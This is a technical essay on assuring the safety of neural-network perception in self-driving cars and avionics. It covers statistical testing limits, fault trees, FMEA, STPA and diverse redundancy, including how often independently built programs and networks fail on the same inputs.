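In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can't show a low enough failure rate for avionics. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, Bishop instead puts an upper limit on the expected number of accidents by accounting for other protections and repairs after each failure. Relying on repairs is harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one failure may cause others.

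### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/p rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from Kalra and Paddock's work. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to Fortune (2016).

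Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. In December 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should be limited to a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection to the 400-year figure is fair, but the larger test would involve the public.

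Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. What such a total can show depends on how common the event is. Fortune gives 32,028 deaths and 2.29 million injuries in about 3 trillion miles of American driving in 2013. At those rates, a fleet could expect:

| Miles driven | Deaths | Injuries |
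|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 8 |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 76 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 760 |

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers has about a one in three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so a record of no deaths over that distance is weak evidence that a fleet is safer. Injuries are common enough to compare over the same distance. A fleet with 40 injuries, instead of the 76 expected at the national average, would almost certainly have a lower injury rate, though this would not prove that it also causes fewer deaths.

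A lower rate does not by itself mean safer driving, because the national figures include country roads, old cars and drunk drivers, while a driverless taxi company chooses its streets and can suspend service in bad weather. The company's figures also combine many software versions. They measure the performance of the whole car, so they can't establish the miss rate of one camera network that works alongside radar and lidar.

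The cars in a fleet also run the same software and drive in many of the same conditions. Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Similarly, a thousand cars that have driven only in one summer have never driven in snow, and the first snowfall could expose the same weakness in all of them.

### What the rule assumes about images

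The 3/p rule assumes that the tests are representative and independent, the labels are correct and the software does not change. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the program must carry nothing over from one demand to the next, unless engineers can treat the whole sequence as a single input. A frozen detector that handles each image separately meets this condition better than most programs do, but the other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

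Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the tests must have exactly the same mix of inputs as real use, not merely a similar one. They describe a program whose developers were sure it didn't depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires only that the test data be "sufficiently similar" to the data in use. How similar the data must be depends on the target failure rate. If the tests leave out a kind of scene that makes up 1 in 1,000 demands, the true miss rate may exceed the tested rate by up to 1 in 1,000, ten times a target of 1 in 10,000.

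Rare scenes are the easiest to leave out of testing, and they can account for most of the risk. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in ordinary conditions but 1 in 5 at dusk in heavy rain, and that 1 in 1,000 demands occurs at dusk in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is about 2.1 in 10,000, and 95% of the misses happen in those rare conditions. Tests that leave them out will measure a miss rate about 20 times too low.

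The images are not independent because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At ten images a second, 30,000 images come from only 50 minutes of video. If each pedestrian stays in view for four seconds, those images show 750 pedestrians, and detecting all of them supports a claim of 1 miss in 250 pedestrians, not 1 in 10,000. Even 750 may overstate the number of independent cases if the pedestrians were all on the same street on the same afternoon. Developers should count separate encounters. They should also keep each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the network may be tested on images recorded a tenth of a second after ones it was trained on.

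Label errors matter more as the target gets stricter. If people mislabel 1 image in 1,000, a set of 30,000 contains about 30 wrong labels, while the 3/p rule allows no failures at all. Testers can recheck every apparent failure, but that won't reveal a pedestrian whom both the labeller and the network missed. Such shared mistakes violate Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that every failure be detected.

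Finally, the result applies only to the version that the engineers tested, on the same hardware, so retraining restarts the count.

### Testing rare conditions more often

Developers can make sure that rare scenes are tested by dividing the demands into groups and testing each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. The overall miss rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of demands in group i and pᵢ is the miss rate in that group. In the rain example, if each group may contribute 0.5 in 10,000 to the total, the rain group may have a miss rate of up to 5%. Showing that it meets this limit takes 60 tests without a miss. With ordinary random sampling, developers would need about 60,000 demands to get 60 scenes from this group.

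The ordinary group still needs 60,000 tests, so meeting a strict target takes many tests even with stratification. The result also depends on the developers' estimates of how common each group is. If heavy rain at dusk is three times as common as they think, its contribution to the overall failure rate could be three times what they allowed for.

With importance sampling, developers test dangerous scenes more often than they occur in use, then correct for this by weighting each failure by the scene's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the tests. If rain makes up 0.1% of scenes in use but half of 1,000 tests, each miss in the rain has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If there are 100 misses, all in the rain, the estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 10,000.

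Importance sampling takes far fewer tests, but ordinary scenes have a weight of about 2, so a single miss in one of them would make the estimate 11 times as high. The method works well only if developers already know roughly where the failures are.

### Simulation and its validity

A simulator can produce as many rainy dusks as the developers want without endangering anyone, and it labels every pedestrian correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises developers to assess the simulator before they rely on it, including whether it suits the purpose, whether its code is correct and how closely its results match reality. It mentions, as possible evidence that simulated images are realistic, that human observers can't tell them from real ones. That is weak evidence when the images are meant for a neural network, which may react to textures that people don't notice.

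Better evidence comes from recreating the simulated scenes on a test track and comparing the detector's outputs. The 3/p rule applies to this comparison too. If the outputs match in all 300 scenes tested, they could still differ in up to 1% of scenes. A million simulated demands without a miss would then not be enough to show a real miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Ullrich and colleagues recommend moving gradually from simulation to real driving while improving both the simulator and the system. This can narrow the gap between simulated and real results, but the amount of real testing still limits how strong a claim the developers can make.

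### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, which would give a probability for every possible rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the part they can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a 2013 version by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines test results with evidence that a program has no faults.

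Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a program has no faults and knows nothing about its failure rate p if it does. After n tests without failure, the probability that it fails on the next demand is

0.5 · p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − p)ⁿ)

If p is tiny, the next demand will probably succeed, and if p is large, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, so the worst case lies in between. It occurs at p ≈ 1.28/n, where the probability that the next demand fails is about 0.28/n. After 30,000 tests, that probability is at most 1 in 108,000. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about 1 in 30,000 for someone with no prior belief.

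Nobody can be 50% sure that a pedestrian detector has no faults, since its developers expect some misses. An engineer might instead be 50% sure that it misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. The same worst-case reasoning then gives a miss rate of 1 in 52,000. This is a real gain, but it depends entirely on the engineer's initial 50% confidence, which is hard to justify because learned components have little track record.

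### Should statistics count as evidence at all?

Aviation and IEC 61508 differ on this. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor treat this as a rejection of statistical evidence, but the passage is about predicting reliability from development data, such as the number of defects found, rather than from testing.

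Daniels and Tudor mainly object that a program's chance of failure is rarely the same each time it runs. For example, a program that can't handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples don't meet the conditions the mathematics requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake that gives no reason to abandon statistics.

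Littlewood and Strigini's best evidence is the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, which was acceptable partly because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the software met this target. Both sides accept that such testing cannot demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor rely instead on nearly 30 years of good experience with software developed under DO-178B and DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a less precise one.

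Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they can in every case. Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument for modest targets, provided that the sampling is sound. Numerical claims still deserve suspicion. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as unlikely as required are often wrong.

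*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes statistical evaluation of learned software as possible in theory but still controversial for safety. An aviation engineer who rejects statistics for hand-written code can rely on reviews, tracing and structural coverage instead. For a pedestrian detector, those techniques mostly assure the inference code, so rejecting statistics would leave very little evidence about how often the detector misses people.

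## Fault trees and failure mode analysis

The rate at which the detector misses people is useful only if engineers can work out from it how often the car will fail to brake. For hardware, they do this with fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that cause it. *PFL* (2023), a paper on a logic for analysing fault trees, lists the FAA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and ISO 26262 among those that require fault trees.

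### A fault tree for the emergency brake

Suppose the car brakes if either the camera network or the radar detects a pedestrian. The unwanted event, called the top event, is "no braking for a pedestrian in the car's path". It happens if the brakes fail, if the control computer fails, or if neither sensor reports the pedestrian. Any one of these is enough, so engineers join them with an OR gate. Neither sensor reports the pedestrian only if the camera channel and the radar both fail, so an AND gate joins those two failures. Another OR gate covers the camera channel, which fails if the camera breaks or the network misses the pedestrian. Events that engineers don't need to break down further are called basic events.

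A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and contains nothing unnecessary. This tree has four, shown here with invented probabilities for one encounter with a pedestrian:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| brakes fail | | 10⁻⁶ |
| control computer fails | | 10⁻⁶ |
| camera breaks and radar misses | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ |
| network misses and radar misses | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

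The sum is 1.21 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 failure in 83,000 encounters. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are this small. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, which they are not when a parked van hides the pedestrian from both sensors. The cut sets are useful even without numbers, because a set with only one event identifies a part whose failure alone disables the whole brake.

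Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what each failure would do to the car. In many versions, they score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. FMEA can reveal effects that nobody had chosen as a top event, such as the car braking with nothing in its way because of a false radar echo. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook combinations.

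### Why software usually has no probability in the tree

The control computer runs hand-written code, and a mistake in that code could also stop the car from braking. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), the recommended practice in aviation is to leave such errors out of the fault tree and deal with them through rigorous development. IEC 61508-3 lists fault tree analysis among its software techniques, and engineers can use it to identify which software faults would be dangerous without estimating how likely they are.

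Leaving the camera network, the largest contributor, out of the example tree would lower the total nearly sixfold, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. Leaving out hand-written code is easier to defend because its developers fix every serious error they find, whereas developers release a detector with a known miss rate.

Pai therefore adds a basic event for "insufficient performance" of the learned component and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. The network's failures are systematic, but they have a probability because the images it receives vary. That probability is the total probability of the images it gets wrong:

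P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of receiving image x, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The same formula applies to a hand-written program with a bug. In practice, though, testers can measure a detector's miss rate, while an undiscovered bug has usually caused no failures to count.

### Does a network have only one failure mode?

In their 2017 analysis of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues argued that existing failure analysis applies to learned components without change. They accepted that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the arrangement of the layers. But these can only raise the component's error rate, so they lead to one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take the same form.

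This is a good argument against inventing exotic failure modes for networks, but "incorrect output" is too broad for an FMEA. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) lists missed and false detections, wrong sizes or positions, unreliable confidence values and late results. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, adds a frozen output, in which a model keeps repeating the same value. These failures have different effects on the car:

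| Failure of the pedestrian detector | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| misses a pedestrian | the car does not brake |
| reports a pedestrian who is not there | the car brakes hard and a vehicle behind hits it |
| places a pedestrian too far away | the car brakes late |
| delivers its result too late | the car brakes late |
| repeats an old result | the car brakes for where the pedestrian used to be |
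| gives a wrong answer with high confidence | the car relies on the camera when it should not |

They also differ in how engineers can detect them. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. An earlier fault tree for this system treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai separates the two because the system can fail to warn pilots while all its parts are running. A self-test that detects failed computers won't detect that a working network has missed a sign.

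FMEA therefore carries over for the effects of a network's failures, provided that engineers divide "incorrect output" into cases like these.

### Ten misses in a row

Deciding what number belongs in the fault tree is harder. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the same person in ten consecutive images. An engineer who puts ten 1% events under an AND gate gets 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At that rate, a car that met one pedestrian every second would fail to brake about once in three trillion years.

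This result is absurd because a person in a dark coat at dusk is still wearing it in the next image, so a detector that missed them once is likely to miss them again. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes a similar case for lidar, in which a detector kept missing a distant car, probably because black surfaces absorb laser light. The paper proposes giving every tracked object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", that can change from one moment to the next but tends to last.

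Three detectors with the same miss rate per image can be very different in use:

| Pattern of misses | Misses per image | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| every image is an independent 1% chance | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1% of pedestrians are hard to see and the detector misses them in 90% of images; it misses the others in 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 290 |
| the detector never sees 1% of pedestrians and always sees the others | 1% | 1 in 100 |

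The figure in the middle row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, and the other pedestrians add almost nothing to it. It is therefore a mistake to enter the miss rate per image in the tree as if each image were a separate component.

In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues split the calculation by scene condition, as in stratified sampling, but they estimate dangerous sequences of errors rather than single misses. How they get from errors in single images to errors in sequences also depends on the condition. If rain or snow disturbs the measured position of an oncoming car, they treat the errors in successive images as independent. They don't if the errors come from how the car's surface reflects light, because the surface stays the same from image to image. This is much better than using one average, but independence within a condition is still an assumption, since "rain" may include some people whom the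 detector nearly always sees and others whom it never does.

Pai's numbers show how much depends on this. The sign detector gets 12 images of each sign and must recognise the sign in at least six. The limit for overlooking a sign is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. With independent images and a 10% miss rate, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵

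which is well within the limit. But if the detector never recognises the 10% of signs that are faded and always recognises the rest, the miss rate per image is still 10% and the system overlooks one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

Pai concedes that consecutive images are not independent and says that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. That restriction is sensible, but 10% is too lenient even as a requirement for a detector whose misses cluster. The separate limit on overlooking a whole sign is the requirement that protects the aircraft. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets that limit would take 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no failures.

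Dalla Corte's thesis, written with Leonardo Helicopters, treats hardware failures and network errors separately. Its example is a network that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. Misleading guidance counts as a major failure, so the probability that the hardware causes it must stay below 10⁻⁵. The network's error may exceed a set tolerance on up to 5% of test inputs, minus a margin for new data. At five outputs a second, that limit would allow up to 900 outputs an hour outside the tolerance.

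The thesis also gives a formula for converting such a percentage to an hourly failure rate. If k bad outputs in a row cause a failure, the rate is (N/k) · pᵏ, where N is the number of outputs per hour and p is the share that are bad. With 18,000 outputs an hour, 5% bad outputs and k = 7, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is better than the hardware target. Dalla Corte wisely left this conversion out of the proposed method, because it assumes that bad outputs are independent of each other, and under that assumption even a component with 5% bad outputs appears to meet the target.

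### Trees made of error sequences

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, keep the fault tree but change its events from single missed detections to patterns of missed detections. In their example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle while its camera takes 150 images. They start from a collision and calculate how long the brakes would have to be off to cause it. They then work back through the driving software and the tracker, which remembers objects from one image to the next. Both are ordinary programs that engineers can analyse.

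In this model, fewer than 19 missed detections in the 150 images cannot cause a collision. With 35 or more, a collision of the highest severity class becomes possible. These limits are cautious, because the tracker can bridge short gaps and some sequences with 19 misses are harmless. The model leaves out reaction delays, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima say engineers should add for a real car.

The analysis stops at the detector because nobody can work backwards through a neural network to find every image that would cause 19 misses. Testers instead estimate how often this pattern of misses occurs in each kind of scene.

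Which pattern of missed detections is dangerous depends on the rest of the car. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also support looking at sequences of misses, because the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the share of images with a detection. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

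Fault tree analysis therefore still works in part for a learned component. The gates above the detector work as before, but the basic event has to be a dangerous sequence in a stated kind of scene, and engineers have to estimate its probability from tests on separate encounters. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, add that engineers must state how uncertain this estimate is, so the event needs a probability above zero even if the detector has passed every test.

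### Bit flips and faulty chips

Fault trees and failure mode analysis still work well for random hardware failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards text refers engineers to the existing lists of faults in IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11. The same techniques also cover some failures that seem specific to neural networks. Salay and colleagues give the example of a neuron that randomly changes its connections, which is a conventional fault in the system that runs the network.

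The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which will hardly ever matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every result that depends on it. In an 8-bit network with weights between −1 and 1, a single flip changes a weight by at most about 1, so quantisation can limit the damage.

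Engineers measure these effects by fault injection. They run the network on a set of images, flip one randomly chosen bit, run it again and compare the outputs, then repeat for many bits. Suppose bits flip in the weight memory at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 2% of the injected flips make the detector lose pedestrians for long enough to matter. The basic event then has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which engineers can enter in the tree beside the corroded connector. This rate doesn't account for any protection from error-detecting codes.

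Here too, the analysis must define how long an error has to last to matter. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of faults in object detection networks, counts a false or missing object as persistent if the error occurs in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images. At 30 images a second, 15 images take half a second, which the study uses as the critical time for reacting to a false object.

How long a fault's effect lasts also depends on where the fault is. A bit flip in an intermediate result usually affects only one image, while a bit flip in a weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weights. A broken multiplier in an accelerator can be worse, because the chip uses the same multiplier for many neurons. Engineers should treat a flipped weight or a broken multiplier as one basic event with a lasting effect, not as a new event in every image.

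Hardware faults are easier to put in a fault tree than missed pedestrians because the rate of memory bit flips does not depend on details of the scene, such as whether someone is wearing a dark coat. Engineers can therefore inject faults at random and measure the results without knowing every scene in which the car will drive. They have to repeat the injections after retraining because the new weights may be more or less sensitive to bit flips.

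### FMEA of the training process

Faults that enter during training are harder to analyse. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends a process FMEA, in which engineers examine the steps that produce the network instead of its parts. For the pedestrian detector, it might include these entries:

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| collecting images | all the night images come from one city | misses on darker roads elsewhere | compare the data with the operating domain |
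| labelling | annotators skip half-hidden people | misses at parked cars | have a second person label a sample |
| splitting the data | the same recording is in the training and test sets | an inflated test score | split by recording |
| exporting | someone exports an older version | known faults return | compare checksums |

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical process that includes a learned component. Its likelihood scale runs from failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failure in more than 5%. Its detection scale runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of overlooking a failure to more than a 1 in 5 chance. The paper warns against reusing its scores, because the process it describes is generic.

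FMEA of the training process is good at finding missing checks, but it can't supply the probability for a fault tree. An engineer knows that a broken connector will cut off the radar signal, but nobody can predict how many pedestrians, if any, a detector will miss because annotators skipped 3% of half-hidden people. FMEA therefore carries over to training only in part, since engineers can still list the causes but usually can't calculate how much each one raises the miss rate.

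### Triggering conditions and Bayesian networks

Another adaptation adds the triggering conditions of ISO 21448 to the tree. Engineers might join "network weak against glare" and "low sun behind the pedestrian" with an AND gate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cause tree this way for a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. One branch traces the function switching on where it shouldn't to a hidden problem in what the perception software had learned. In its ISO 26262 analysis, the team had assigned the function no integrity level because the driver stays responsible, so an engineer who looked only at functions with a level would have skipped this one.

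Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always find triggering conditions, or that they need to. A network may miss an object because of the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. To prove that such a feature was the cause, engineers would often have to change only that feature of the image, which may be impossible. They can still measure how often dangerous sequences occur in each kind of scene without knowing the cause.

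That is true, but the measured rate is only as reliable as the division into scenes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can help engineers choose the scenes, so searching for causes is still useful in practice.

Bayesian networks replace the gates with conditional probabilities. An AND or OR gate has a fixed output for each combination of inputs, while a Bayesian network can represent a detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% in heavy rain at dusk. The same "rain" node can also influence the radar and the braking distance. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) is one example of this approach.

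The drawback is the amount of data required. An AND gate needs no measurements of its own, but a detector node that depends on five conditions with five values each needs 3,125 miss rates, one for each combination. Engineers can reduce that number by assuming that some conditions don't affect each other, but that is the same kind of assumption that made ten misses in a row look impossible.

### STPA: accidents without a broken part

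Engineers use fault trees and FMEA to look for failures, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for unsafe control. Abbaspour and colleagues describe STPA as modelling a system's controllers, sensors, actuators, people and surroundings to find unsafe control actions and the scenarios that lead to them.

For the emergency brake, engineers would first draw a diagram showing that the driver and the brake software both control the brakes, and that the software relies on the camera and radar. They would then ask when giving or not giving a braking command could be dangerous. The software might not brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake when nobody is in the way, brake too late or release the brakes too soon. Each answer becomes a constraint, such as "do not release the brakes while a pedestrian may still be in front of the car".

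Finally, the engineers look for ways the car could break that constraint. As the car gets close, the pedestrian's legs and then most of the body may leave the camera's view. The detector then stops reporting a pedestrian, the tracker deletes the person after a few images, and the software releases the brakes. Every part has done what its developers intended, so engineers who looked only for broken parts would miss this accident.

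The analysis also includes people. Salay and colleagues warned in a 2017 paper that drivers may stop paying attention because they think an assistance system is smarter than it is, and may lose the skill to step in. ISO 26262's definition of a hazard doesn't cover this because nothing has malfunctioned, and the paper recommended broadening the definition.

STPA still works for learned software because engineers can treat the network as a source of possibly wrong information without reading its parameters. But it gives no failure rate, and its results depend on which scenarios the analysts think of. Direct comparisons with FMEA are scarce. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models, using the same interviews and workshops as input. One researcher led both analyses, so differences in the results may come from the analyst as much as from the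 methods.

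## Diverse redundancy

If the camera and the radar fail independently, we can multiply their failure probabilities, as in the brake's fault tree. Two channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would then together miss 1 in a million.

Two identical computers largely protect against random hardware failures, but not against systematic ones. If both run the same detector on the same image, they miss the same person. Engineers therefore use diverse redundancy, in which separate teams, algorithms or sensors do the same job in different ways. This is meant to prevent common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a misread requirement or a fault in a shared power supply, makes all the channels fail at once.

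### The credit for a second channel

ISO 26262 rewards independent channels with lower integrity levels. As *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, engineers may split a safety requirement into redundant requirements, each of which achieves the safety goal without the other. They assign these to separate elements, which can then have a lower ASIL. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, each keeps the original level. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists the permitted splits:

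| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |

QM stands for ordinary quality management, with no ASIL requirements. An ASIL D pedestrian detector could consist of two ASIL B detectors. Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers such splits and the analysis of dependent failures required to justify them.

Besides saving work, the split might help a developer who can't assure one learned network at ASIL D but can assure two at ASIL B. Whether this works depends on how often the two networks fail together.

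### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known evidence on this question comes from hand-written code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs. Airbus used two such programs for the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

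Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

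The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round results. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on the difficulty of the problem, not on the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

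The result drew enough criticism that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Short programs by students may not represent industrial software, although the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence had failed for this problem, and that a redundant system may therefore be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts.

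### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If p is the average of θ over the inputs met in use, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is

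P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so independence requires that no input be harder than another.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on 10% of those, and no program fails on the rest:

| Event | If failures were independent | With hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| one program fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
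| two programs both fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| at least two of three fail | 3 in 1,000,000 | 280 in 1,000,000 |

Two programs fail together 100 times as often as predicted. The second program still reduces failures, but tenfold instead of a thousandfold. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, a majority vote needed 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion. Five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently. On inputs where most programs fail, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

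In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and found that this makes joint failures less likely. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. If versions built with method A can fail only on one 1% of inputs, and versions built with method B only on a different 1%, the two never fail together. For a pair of neural networks, then, whether they tend to fail on the same images matters more than how much their internals differ.

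Nominal differences between programs may not be enough to prevent shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. The programs varied in coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

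Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes judging voting by how much of the improvement expected from independently failing programs it achieves. The trios did fairly well on this measure, achieving about two thirds. But voting among three such independent programs would have averaged less than one failure, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

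### Do networks share more errors than programs?

Neural networks seem to share more errors with each other than people do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared 16 image classifiers with human observers and found that two different networks were more likely to err on the same images than two people were. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that classifiers still resembled each other after researchers varied their training labels and basic architecture.

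How much variety developers gain depends on what they change. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that changing the architecture affected the networks' shared errors little more than the tiny random differences in a graphics processor's arithmetic did. Most images were either easy for nearly all the networks or hard for nearly all of them, which is an extreme form of Eckhardt and Lee's condition for joint failure.

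Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, were more optimistic. They compared 82 models and found that errors overlapped most between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap shrank as they changed the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and was smallest when the models had learned from different data. Combining a standard classifier with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% gave 83.4% accuracy. One model trained on separately collected images and captions was better at classifying man-made objects, while the standard one was better at classifying images of nature.

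Both studies suggest that changing the architecture adds little diversity. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) also supports the emphasis on data. In its experiments, two networks with the same architecture but very different training images shared fewer errors than two different architectures trained on the same images. The paper's proposed explanation is that flexible networks all pick up the same shortcuts from a data set. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, every detector trained on them may learn to look for pavements.

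Some errors remain whichever model the developers use. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers that tell similar species and objects apart, found a group of images that no current method could classify, so combining methods did not help. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify crops in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pixel would be expected, even with each model wrong on about 30% of the pixels. In one training run, 83% of the errors on the pixels that every model got wrong were cases of mistaking one particular class for another. The paper concluded that the light measurements themselves were ambiguous. A sensor that measures something else might therefore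 fix these errors, but another network would not.

### Pairs of object detectors

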